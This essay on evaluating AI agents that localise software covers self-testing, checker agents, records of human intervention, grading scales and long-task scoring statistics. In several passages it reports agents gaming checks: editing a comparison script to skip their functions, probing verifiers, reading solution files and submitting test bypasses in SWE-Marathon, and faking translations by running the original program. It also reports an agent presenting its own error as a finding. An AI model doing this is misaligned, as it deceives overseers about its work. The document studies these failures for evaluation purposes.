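Pictures in a report need the same scrutiny. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a job in which an agent had to deliver a 3D model of a bathroom and a rendered view of it. GPT-5.5 made the view with an image generator, so it looked good even though the 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A screenshot of the Arabic checkout page is therefore evidence only if the trajectory shows the agent taking it in a browser.

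### Telling the agent to test

AgentSWE tried a seemingly obvious remedy by telling the builder to test its program. The builder had to write at least six different test cases of its own, note the expected results before each run, run the program on them from start to finish, look at every rendered page, and keep a written log of faults and their causes.

On PDF translation, the average hidden score over three runs rose from 39.2 to 48.9. On slides it went from 29.6 to 31.2, and the three scores were closer together. The standard error of the 9.7-point difference on PDF translation is about 11 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Another long prompt, which prescribed the program's design, left the PDF translation score unchanged and lowered the slides score to 7.4.

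The experiment is too small to rule out a useful gain from a page of instructions on testing, but it does show that the instructions were not enough to make the results good.

An agent's own tests can also repeat its mistakes. If the agent believes that Arabic has two plural forms, it will write a test that expects two, and the test will pass. A better test takes the expected forms from CLDR or another outside source.

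After the run, the evaluator can grade the agent's tests by planting the eight faults in the agent's finished application and counting how many the tests catch.

Test strength = faults that make at least one of the agent's tests fail / faults planted

An agent might write 60 tests that all pass on its own version but catch only two of the eight faults, a strength of 25%. Counting the tests alone would make its checking look much better than that.

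### Separate agents as checkers

Another approach is to have different agents check the work. *BabelArena* did this with a method called BabelFlow when adapting agent benchmarks to 23 languages. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out which text the software depended on, and a smaller Qwen model translated it. Three agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.7 Max and Claude Opus 4.8, then each compared the original with the translation, checking that the files were complete, names matched across them and the meaning was the same.

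The checkers also performed the same actions in both versions and compared the results. For the booking application, a checker could book the same slot in English and in Arabic and compare the two database records. None of the checkers saw the others' reports, and the method kept every problem any of them raised.

People then reviewed each reported problem, because the checkers could be wrong. They discarded false alarms, traced real faults to their source and guided the corrections. The cycle ended only when no problem remained.

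In the trial on 40 tasks, the shared list of terms cut the number of tasks with broken references from eight to three before any checking. The checking agents and human reviewers together cut it to one, but nearly doubled the number of tokens used. The researchers did not test the checking agents without the human reviewers or publish the share of false alarms, so the result doesn't show what an unaided agent would gain from a team of checkers.

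The scores on the finished benchmark suggest that agents often don't reread what they deliver. On its travel and shopping tasks, the five tested models kept to the user's language throughout in 57.5% to 90.0% of runs. The researchers inspected 20 of the inconsistent runs and found that 13 put English text, such as "Let me compile a travel plan now", before a plan in another language. Anyone who read the reply would have seen this fault, which is the same kind as an English sentence left in a reminder email.

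A reviewing agent can also approve bad work for a month. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* reports that developer Maurice Heumann used Claude and Codex agents to reconstruct the source code of the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from the finished program. At first, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it.

The code was very readable but wrong, because the agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. The reviewer had no objective standard to apply, so it approved the code. It also treated the agents' comments defending their changes as instructions. The team tried to repair the first month's work, which took longer than starting again would have.

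Heumann then added a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original program byte by byte. The agents immediately tried to bypass it by pasting in machine instructions and by editing the script to skip their functions. Heumann banned the shortcuts and made the build system detect changes to the script. After almost two more months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly. Cheaper models, whose results had been extremely bad, became usable because they could use the script's output to find their errors.

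This is one developer's account, and besides adding the check, the team deleted all comments, switched to the compiler used for the original game and added more agents. Still, the reviewer had the same access to the code throughout, so the lack of a standard is a convincing explanation for its failure.

Lewis describes a similar project in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, where the test is an exact match. The agent's instructions are to give up on a function after more than ten attempts without progress. In a brief trial, Claude Opus 4.5 matched five of seven functions that Sonnet 4.5 had found too difficult, so models can perform very differently even with a good check.

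Many German translations of the same text can be correct, so a localisation can't be checked byte for byte against an original. Parts of the task do have firm standards, since the English pages should not change and CLDR gives the date formats. A reviewing agent can apply those standards reliably, but it has to judge for itself whether a reminder sounds polite.

### How models rate their own work

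An agent also judges its work when it decides to stop, and recent evidence suggests that it is too lenient. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference would keep its own stiff German over a better professional translation.

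An agent can look at its results and still mistake its own error for a fact about what it is testing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra saw the failures and presented them as an important finding about the models it was testing. In the booking application, an agent could similarly open the German appointment list, see that it was empty and conclude that the test patient had no bookings, when its own changes had broken the list.

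In The Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, an academic describes editing a paper by Claude Fable 5 line by line, then asking Fable and many other AI systems to compare the two versions. Nearly all of them rated the edited version far worse. This is a single case, and readers may disagree about which version is better. But the other systems had not written the paper, so models may prefer machine-written prose in general, not just their own.

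An evaluator can separate the two preferences with pairs of unlabelled German texts, one by the agent and one by a professional translator. Native speakers choose the better text in each pair, and so does the agent.

Self-preference = pairs where the agent picks its own text and the speakers pick the other / pairs where the speakers pick the other

If the speakers prefer the professional's text in 12 pairs and the agent picks its own in 9 of them, self-preference is 75%. The evaluator then shows the same pairs to a different model. If that model also picks the agent's text in about 9 of the 12, the cause is probably a general bias toward machine-written German.

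These results are a reason not to use an agent's rating of its own work as part of its score. A judge model from another company is less prone to self-preference, but may share the agent's taste. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the work in real applications and inspects it as a client would, and still concluded that human judges are necessary.

### Prompting and tools, or a lasting weakness

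People who think that self-checking is a matter of prompting and tools can point to Heumann's project, where cheap models did useful work once they had a reliable check. The AgentSWE builders also did much better with two scored examples than with none. In one AgentSWE run, an agent received a score of zero on all 50 visible cases. It found that its program no longer sent a required authorisation code, restored the code and tested the whole program against a stand-in for the server. The final version, which also had a revised search strategy, scored 46 on the hidden cases, compared with 18 for the starting program. An agent with clear feedback can therefore find a fault, fix it and test the result.

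On this view, the owner's agent mostly needs a browser, some test patients and a one-sentence instruction to open every page in both languages.

The opposing view is that agents lack something that instructions cannot supply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left defects unfixed after its feedback had identified them, and Heumann's agents attacked the check. The problem also appears in the newest models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi judges that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. If told to test its work, such an agent might write tests that are easy to pass.

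Both sides can accept that an outside standard helps, but they disagree about how well an agent can recognise faults without one. The evidence for a lasting weakness is strongest where there is no such standard. Hong's models misjudged quality on open-ended work, and Heumann's reviewer failed until it had something exact to compare with. For localisation, I therefore expect a prompt and a browser to help a great deal with leftover English and broken placeholders, and much less with stiff German or a rude reminder.

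The evaluator can test this by repeating the planted-fault trial with the bare request, with an instruction to open every page, and with an automatic checker that the agent can run.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Finds few faults with the bare request and most when told to look | The agent can check its work but doesn't do so unprompted |
| Opens every page when told to, and still finds few | The agent doesn't recognise the faults it sees |
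| Finds few until it has the automatic checker | The agent needs an outside standard |
| Repairs few even with the list of faults | The agent lacks the skill to fix them |

Repeating the trial on an older and a newer model from the same company would show which of these problems shrink as models improve.

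## Establishing how much the agent did alone

An agent deserves credit for finding a fault only if nobody pointed it out first, and for planning the work or deciding when to stop only if nobody did that for it. But most accounts of agents localising software come from the people who directed them. A practice owner who says "the agent did it" may have typed one sentence, or may have written two pages of instructions, sent back three drafts and repaired the reminder emails by hand.

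### What to write down

An evaluator needs seven records before calling a run unaided. For each record, the last column of the table shows how the evaluator would overstate what the agent did alone if that record were missing.

| Record | Example from the booking application | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| The exact request, with any earlier attempts | "Make the application available in German (de-DE) and Arabic (ar-EG)" | A third try with better wording looks like a first try |
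| Instruction files and skills the agent could read | A file that lists the six Arabic plural categories | The agent gets credit for knowledge that a person wrote down |
| Translation scaffolding already in the code | A working library and an English message file | Translating one file passes for localising a program |
| Every intervention | "The reminders are still in English" | The agent appears to have found the fault itself |
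| Who chose the plan | The owner asked for the language to go in the patient record | Following steps looks like planning |
| Who decided it was finished | The owner sent the work back twice | Nobody learns that the agent stopped too early |
| The unedited final state | A copy of the code from the moment the agent stopped | Human repairs raise the agent's score |

Earlier attempts and changes to the request are easy to overlook because the successful run doesn't show them. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's developers can accept (merge) or close. In one case, the developer corrected a name that Copilot had chosen, closed the pull request and assigned the same job again. Copilot repeated the mistake, so the developer reworded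 the job's title. The third attempt needed the same correction, but the developer merged it.

A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and it can contain the whole plan. GitHub's *Lingo.dev Localization (i18n) Agent* is a ready-made agent description that requires the agent to start by calling a checklist tool, which then specifies each step. If the practice owner used it, the agent would receive the ten-word request along with a list of steps that the owner never saw. Guidance can also be in files with unfamiliar names. *Continuous localization with L10N.md* (pepicrft, 2026) describes how the developer-tools company Tuist keeps its localisation context in files called L10N.md, which an evaluator who saved only CLAUDE.md would miss.

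Existing scaffolding can mean that most of the localisation work is done before the agent starts. GitHub's *next-intl-add-language*, a skill for web applications that already use the next-intl translation library, has the agent translate `en.json` and register the new language in the routing code. Doing this well shows that the agent can translate, but someone else chose the library, found the strings and replaced the sentences that the code assembled from fragments.

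An evaluator can record who chose the plan by listing the decisions in a run and assigning each one to the person or the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to read the transcripts. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. So even if an agent wrote all the code, a person may have planned most of the work.

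### Approvals, answers, corrections and rescues

An intervention is any human input after the run starts that changes what the agent does. Some interventions replace more of the agent's work than others.

| Kind | What the person does | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Permits a step that the agent proposed | "Yes, install the library" | Count it, and treat a refusal as a correction |
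| Answer | Supplies information that the agent asked for | "Keep prices in euros" | Accept it if only the owner could know |
| Correction | Reveals a fault or a missing part | "The reminders are still in English" | Give no credit for finding that fault |
| Rescue | Does part of the work, or removes an obstacle that stopped the run | The owner rewrites the email template | Don't count the run as an unaided success |

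Approvals of single commands are weak evidence of human involvement, because people grant nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely.

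The evaluator should record plan approvals separately from command approvals, because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The number of approvals also depends on settings. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have used the automatic check unless the user had chosen another default. A November session with no approvals may therefore have had as much human direction as a June session with forty.

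Corrections can look like questions. "Have you looked at the emails?" doesn't say that anything is wrong, but it gives away the part of the job that the agent may have forgotten. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, call such a message a nudge and count it as a fifth of a correction:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

If the owner makes two corrections and asks three such questions, the figure is 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6. The 0.2 weight for questions suits ordinary programming help better than a test of unaided work. In localisation, the difficulty is often remembering that the emails exist, so a question that names them should count as a full correction.

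SWE-Together rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions and let a simulated user step in when the agent went wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs with an average User Correction of 1.38 per task, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with 2.17. Across the seven models tested, better models needed less correction (a correlation of −0.92), partly because the simulated user responds to mistakes. Even the best model needed more than one correction per task on average, so an evaluator who reported its 63% pass rate alone would credit it with the simulated user's help.

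Agents sometimes need help for reasons unrelated to their ability. In one of the tasks that Sohail and colleagues examined, Copilot timed out after five steps, then did most of the work once the developer told it to retry. An evaluator can discard such a run and start another, provided they do the same when a run that was going well times out.

### The state in which the agent left the program

The easiest way to separate the agent's work from the person's is to copy the code before every intervention and again when the agent stops, then run the hidden tests on each copy. If the German and Arabic versions pass 14 of 20 checks when the agent first reports that it has finished, and 19 after the owner makes two corrections, the unaided score is 14. If the owner interrupts the agent halfway through, the score from that copy is only a minimum, because the agent might have found some of the faults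 later.

Without these copies, the finished program shows only the combined work of the person and the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived in the developers' commits. *SWE-Touch* (2026) analysed the SWE-chat sessions and found that 59% of them contained changes that users had made to the project themselves. Human edits can also hurt an agent. When SWE-Touch inserted incorrect edits during a run, 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the conflicting code at the end.

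In their Copilot study, Sohail and colleagues report that 58% of the pull requests had no human intervention. By this they mean that no developer sent Copilot a comment, which does not establish that Copilot did the work alone.

| Condition | Pull requests | Share of all 7,581 |
|---|---|---|
| No developer comment to Copilot | 4,376 | 58% |
| And the developers merged it | 2,729 | 36% |
| And no developer added commits | about 1,690 | about 22% |

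Some of the closed pull requests may have been good work that the project no longer needed, so 22% is not a success rate. The data also end in November 2025, before the current models were released. Still, quoting 58% as the share of jobs that Copilot finished alone would overstate the record by a factor of about 2.6.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the largest published set of measurements. Researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. They used a privacy-preserving tool and had Claude classify why each turn stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

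People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

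Other researchers have since measured similar things.

| Study | Turns it covers | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, all interactive use to early 2026 | about 45 seconds | over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, open-source developers, to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code at companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

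How long an agent runs is a poor measure of how independently it works. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automatic build and test process. The company counts in whole minutes starting at one, so its median of one minute is the lowest value possible. An agent localising the booking application might also spend an hour waiting for a slow test suite, and a faster model might do twice the work in half the time.

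An evaluator who counted only interruptions would also miss most of the help users give, including about nine tenths of their objections in the SWE-chat data. Users there interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but pushed back after 45.7% of prompts, usually with a correction or a report that something had failed. The two studies disagree on whether Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked less often, in about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic found that it asked more often. The difference may come from the users, since the SWE-chat developers are early adopters who chose to record their sessions.

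None of this measures unaided work directly. Both of Anthropic's studies cover interactive sessions, and its study of expertise excludes sessions that run without a person present, which most closely match the practice owner's request. The figures are more useful as a reason to be cautious about anecdotes. If developers object to about half of an agent's responses, an account of a four-month project that mentions no corrections has probably left some out.

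### Who did what in the documented projects

The best-known accounts of AI localisation come from people with a stake in the result. They are still useful because several describe the human work in detail.

Sierra's engineer reports that a team of ten at Slack took nine to twelve months to prepare the product for four locales. At Sierra, the engineer used coding agents to do similar work for Spanish and Japanese in less than four months, with four more locales to follow. The engineer points out that the products differ and that the experience at Slack helped a great deal.

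The agents rewrote text across more than 900 files. The engineer wrote the script that sent them the files in batches of about 30, which implies at least 30 rounds of correction. After each batch, the engineer read every changed file, collected the mistakes, had an agent explain them and improved the instructions for the next batch. The engineer also designed the architecture, native speakers reviewed the translations and colleagues approved the changes. Untranslated strings still turn up in less-visited parts of the product. The account gives no error rate, number of corrections, share of code that the engineer rewrote or hours worked by the native speakers. An experienced engineer working with agents saved five months or more, but we can't tell how much of that saving came from the agents.

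The second project looks much closer to unaided work. Foojay's *Translating a Website into 8 Languages with AI Agents in One Night* (2026) is the maker's own account of adding eight languages in about seven hours to java.evolved, a site that shows 112 modern Java patterns beside their older equivalents. According to Oracle (2026), the maker is Bruno Borges, who works at Microsoft and on GitHub's developer relations team, and the agents were GitHub's Copilot.

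Borges asked an agent for a plan, and it suggested keeping labels separate from content, falling back to English where a translation was missing and listing the languages in one file. Borges merged the plan after five days and 12 review comments, so the seven hours don't include the planning. He then directed a local agent through the changes to the site's generator, the only part he said needed "significant intervention". Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese came next, and then six agents worked in parallel on one language each, all with the same prompt.

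By then the remaining work was small and regular. Each agent had to add a line to the list of languages, translate a file of about 60 labels and produce 112 content files. The agent working on Arabic also noticed that the page had to run from right to left and added the code for it without being asked, which is good evidence of one kind of initiative. But the change also reversed the Java code samples and the navigation bar. Borges found the fault on the live site, and an agent repaired it 13 minutes after he reported it.

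The article says this bug was the only thing that required human intervention, but its timeline also includes review of the plan, direction of the infrastructure work, a repair to the deployment process and a person merging every pull request. It reports no review by native speakers. Borges merged five of the languages, a total of 560 content files, within 66 minutes of the first pull request opening. Even if he had read without a break, he would have had about seven seconds per file, so the accuracy of most of the text is unknown. The site is also static, with no bookings, emails or patient records through which a language choice could get lost.

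Salesforce's project is much larger but offers less evidence about agents. Marshall's *How AI Rebuilt Salesforce’s Decades-Old Localization Pipeline* describes how the company now translates each release into up to 34 languages. A translation can pass through up to 85 prompt stages, which add grammar rules, terminology and product context, then edit and check the text. People designed the stages and turned decades of style guides and glossaries into material for the models, and human reviewers still check the output and refine the prompts.

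The company's localisation costs fell by 50% to 90%, depending on the workflow. Marshall, who heads the localisation team, doesn't say how many reviewers there are, what share of translations they change or how often errors reach customers. No agent chose the steps, and the interview doesn't describe converting an English-only program, so the case is evidence about translation at scale in a process designed largely by people.

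Apple's guidance describes a procedure and reports no results, but it shows what a maker of such tools thinks an agent needs. When the developer types "Translate my app into Italian", Xcode adds the language, collects the strings, supplies the surrounding code and points out similar strings to keep terms consistent. Seelemann (2026), in *Using Xcode 27’s localization skills over MCP*, found that the translation skill behind this feature contains long instructions on context and terminology and 56 style guides for languages and their variants, so the agent works from much more than the developer's request.

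Apple tells developers to check afterwards that text fits, test right-to-left languages and get feedback from people who live in each region. Xcode labels the agent's translations "Machine Translated" to distinguish them from the developer's own. An evaluator could save those labels at the end of a run to record which texts the agent wrote.

According to Anthropic's article on auto mode, a team at Adobe built a loop in which agents make and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries and 30 languages. Engineers then review the finished pull requests. The other accounts barely describe this kind of checking by agents. But the team built the loop, and Anthropic, which sells the agent, gives no figures for how often the engineers send pages back.

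### A grading scale

Existing scales mostly describe how a person works with an agent. One gives the user five roles, from operator to observer, but participants in a pilot of Wu and colleagues' developer survey found these hard to interpret, and the researchers replaced them. The high end of one scale in Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* is a system that takes work from a queue and needs a person only when something fails. Such a system could still be following a person's detailed plan. For localisation, it is more useful to grade how much the record can prove the agent did alone.

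| Grade | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent drafted under direction | A person chose the steps and corrected the work along the way |
| 2. Agent carried out a set plan | A person or the project's files supplied the plan, and the agent completed it without correction |
| 3. Agent planned and did the work | The agent chose the steps from a goal, and a person found the remaining faults |
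| 4. Agent planned, did and checked | The agent also found and repaired faults without a hint, and a person decided when to stop |
| 5. Agent planned, did, checked and finished | The agent stopped by itself, reported accurately, and its unedited result passed the hidden tests |

Answers that only the owner could give, such as the currency for Cairo, don't lower the grade. If a record is missing, the evaluator should give the highest grade that the remaining records prove.

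| Project | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 1 | The engineer designed the process and corrected every batch |
| java.evolved, plan and infrastructure | 1 | An agent drafted the plan, but Borges revised it and directed the building |
| java.evolved, parallel translations | 2 | The agents followed the agreed plan; for Arabic, Borges found the fault afterwards |
| Salesforce | 1 at most | People fixed the stages and reviewed the output |
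| Apple's procedure | 2 at most, if a run goes well | Xcode supplies the method and the developer does the checking |
| Adobe | 2 at most | The team built the loop; the number of corrections is unknown |

It is better to grade each part of a job than to give one grade to the whole, as the java.evolved entries show. The Arabic agent did more than its plan required, and an average over the project would hide both that and the five days of review. The size of the job also has to appear beside the grade. Sohail and colleagues looked closely at two pull requests that Copilot had completed with no help and developers had merged, and both corrected typing errors. Work like that could earn a 5, but the practice owner would learn very little from it about moving 600 strings into two languages.

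## Scoring long tasks over repeated runs

An agent localising the booking application has hundreds of chances to go wrong, compared with one when it corrects a typing error. It may also get a different result each time it tries. A fair score has to allow for both the many chances of error and the variation between runs.

### How small errors add up

Patients never see the linter rule, and a bad survey of the code matters only through the failures it causes later. That leaves eight of the ten steps, all of which must succeed before a patient can use the application in Arabic. Suppose the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance that all eight steps succeed is:

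0.95⁸ = 0.66

At 97% per step, the chance of a clean run over eight steps is 0.97⁸ = 0.78, twelve points higher than at 95%. The difference grows with length. The chance of a clean run drops below one half at 14 steps with 95% per step, and at 23 steps with 97%.

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to show what results on a long task would look like if length itself did no harm. A low score on a long task may mean only that the agent had more chances to fail. They call the calculation's two assumptions deliberately strong, and a localisation job breaks both.

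Errors often share a cause. If the agent overlooks the email templates in its survey, the email strings stay in the code, with English plurals and date formats. One mistake then causes several failures in the same run, which leaves more runs without any. In the extreme case, where the same 5% of runs fail every step, 95% of runs succeed. Errors can also cause further errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which early mistakes raised the error rate of later steps for models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 stayed relatively stable up to turn 100.

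Self-checking breaks the assumption that errors stay unrepaired. Suppose the agent still gets 5% of steps wrong but finds and repairs two in five of those errors:

Success per step = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97

Checking alone raises the success rate for the whole job from 66% to 78%, counting only the errors it repairs. But as *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes, a model that reconsiders its work can also spoil correct answers. If the agent ruins 2% of the steps it had right, success per step falls to 0.951 and success on the whole job falls to 67%. An evaluator who counts only the repairs would therefore greatly overstate the improvement.

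### Pass rate, pass^k and best of k

With a pass rate of *p*, the chance that *k* independent runs all succeed, written pass^k, is *p*ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, often written pass@k or "best of k", is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Pass rate | All three runs succeed (pass^3) | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 29% | 96% |
| 78% | 48% | 99% |

The same agent can therefore score 48%, 78% or 99%, depending on the measure. The practice owner will run the agent once, so the pass rate is the relevant figure. A software company that repeats the job after every release cares more about pass^k, since one bad release reaches patients. The best-of-three score is useful only to someone who can tell which run succeeded, so it doesn't help an owner who reads neither German nor Arabic.

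With several tasks, the evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each one and then average the results. An agent that always passes one task and always fails another has a pass rate of 50% and a pass^3 of 50%. An agent that passes each task half the time has the same pass rate but a pass^3 of 12.5%.

Five runs are too few to estimate any of these figures precisely. If four of the five succeed, the observed success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) of about 38% to 96%. The corresponding range for pass^3 is 5% to 90%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, but cubing an uncertain rate overestimates pass^3 on average. A better estimate is 40%, because four of the ten ways to pick three of the five runs contain only successes.

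Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side of an 80% pass rate takes roughly 60 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an agent that passes 66% of its runs and one that passes 78%, an evaluator would need more than 200 runs of each. Few evaluators can do that many runs of a job that lasts hours, so reports of localisation trials should give the interval and avoid ranking agents whose pass rates are close.

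### Credit for a product that is 95% translated

Suppose two agents each leave 30 of the application's 600 strings in English. Agent A misses the help page, and agent B misses all the emails. The table shows their scores under four methods. For the weighted score, the evaluator gives booking 4 points, moving and cancelling appointments 2, emails 3 and the help page 1.

| Scoring method | Agent A: English help page | Agent B: English emails |
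|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Share of strings translated | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weighted parts | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Weighted parts, but 0 for any blocker | 0.90 | 0 |

All-or-nothing scoring and the share of strings both fail to distinguish the two agents, even though patients in Cairo can't read agent B's reminders. The last two methods separate them, but somebody has to choose the weights and blockers before the first run, or they will be tempted to choose them to suit the results.

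*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores 46 long command-line tasks by weighted parts, as PolyWorkBench does with its Grade. The parts usually count equally, but the final goal can count for more. A task normally counts as solved if it scores at least 0.95. If a localisation evaluator scored by the share of strings translated and used the same threshold, the application with English emails would pass with a score of exactly 0.95.

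Partial credit matters most when almost every run fails. The researchers ran 17 models once on each task, for 782 runs in total. Only 50 runs reached 0.95, while 241 scored below 0.05 and made no real progress. The other 491 (63%) fell in between, and pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden their partial progress. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but scored as high as 0.94 on one. Ten of the 17 models would have tied at zero if the researchers had required full marks.

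xAI's Grok 4.5 did best, with 28.3% of tasks solved at the 0.95 threshold and 19.6% at full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved 15.2% at 0.95. Since each model tried each task once, that is 13 tasks against 7, and the confidence intervals (17% to 43%, and 8% to 28%) overlap. The time limit also held scores down. MiniMax M3 used an average of 90.0 minutes out of a permitted 90, so practically all its runs ended because time ran out.

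### Whole projects and the rate of cheating

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that each of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. The tasks include rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in the language Rust and building a working copy of the chat program Slack. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, with time limits of two to ten hours, and no combination solved more than 30%. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were from spring 2026.

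Runs used 27.2 million tokens on average, but the median was 7.6 million and the largest run used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of these tokens. Most of the rest came from the harness resending the conversation to the model at every step. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in the Terminus 2 harness and 4.8 million in Codex, so a token count, like the scores in PolyWorkBench, means little unless the harness is known. Runs that used more tokens than others on the same task were no more likely to succeed. The fifth of runs with the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%.

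For some of the copied products, a second agent opens the finished program and uses it as a person would. The final score is the lower of the test score and the score from this inspection. This suits localisation well, because the tests can pass when a booking reaches the database, even if a patient can't find the button behind an Arabic menu.

Long runs also give agents time to look for ways around the tests. Desai and colleagues had a language model read every trajectory and rate how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one step that looked like cheating, such as probing the verifier or reading a solution file. In 132 runs (10.2%), the finished work contained a deliberate bypass of the tests, and none of these runs earned any credit. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

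The zero is reassuring about the defences, but it covers only the cheating that the researchers found. They call their rates lower bounds because a bypass that fooled the verifier and left no trace in the trajectory would look like an honest pass.

They also used GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, to sort failures by cause. Of 746 failed runs in a subset of the tasks, 141 failed because the harness or environment broke down before the agent did anything. Among the 526 failures they could blame on the agent, the program did not work in 42%, the agent ran out of time in 31%, and 15% involved cheating. In all but two of the 526, the trajectory also showed that the agent had checked its work poorly, so better tests might have exposed the fault before it submitted the work.

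### A fall from 91.3% to 15.3%

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rewrite 21 complete programs in another programming language. Its hidden tests run the old and new programs with the same input and compare the output, so they don't depend on how the agent organised its code. A localisation benchmark could test the English pages in the same way, comparing their output before and after localisation.

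| Size of the original program | Programs | Average share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 7 | 66.9% |
| Over 50,000 lines | 11 | 15.3% |

The study ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, models from late 2025, once per program in each of two harnesses. The scores are therefore out of date, and the reasons for failure are more useful.

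On large programs the agents often stopped early. They had four hours, but the average run took between 16 and 39 minutes, depending on the agent. Codex's version of Hugo, a 122,000-line website generator, had 1,059 lines. For the task manager taskwarrior, the agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. The researchers blame poor planning, since the agents covered the visible features and left out the rest.

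Some scores depended on a single bug. One agent's version of tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, was nearly complete but miscounted by one line and passed only 3.6% of the tests. A misplaced translation of the status "confirmed" could lower the booking application's score in the same way.

The average for small programs is just as sensitive to a single result. Codex scored 0 on one of the three, and without that result the average would have been 99.6%.

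Instructions against shortcuts also mattered. In an early trial on ten programs, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but in five cases its "translation" started the original program, and in two others it used an outside library or someone else's existing version. The researchers then banned these methods in the prompt. An agent localising the booking application could take a similar shortcut by adding a browser widget that sends each page to an online translation service. The pages would appear in Arabic even though the agent had not moved any strings. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether that counts, and state any ban in the request.

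### Whether length itself does harm

The fall in RepoMod-Bench has several possible causes. Large programs give an agent more chances to fail, but some also contain harder parts, such as a symbolic mathematics engine, and the agent's own earlier mistakes may make later work harder. Peng and colleagues propose a way to test for an effect of length. The evaluator divides the job into stages and starts the agent at each stage from a correct copy of the work so far. Multiplying the stage results gives an expected success rate, and comparing it with full runs gives the horizon residual:

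Horizon residual = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

Suppose an agent passes each of the eight localisation steps 95% of the time when it starts from a correct copy, but finishes the whole job in 40% of full runs. The expected rate is 0.95^8, or 66%, and the residual is ln(0.66 / 0.40) = 0.51, so the agent does worse over the full job than its step results predict. A residual of zero would mean that the number of steps fully explains why the agent passes full runs less often than single steps. A negative residual would suggest that the agent repairs its errors along the way.

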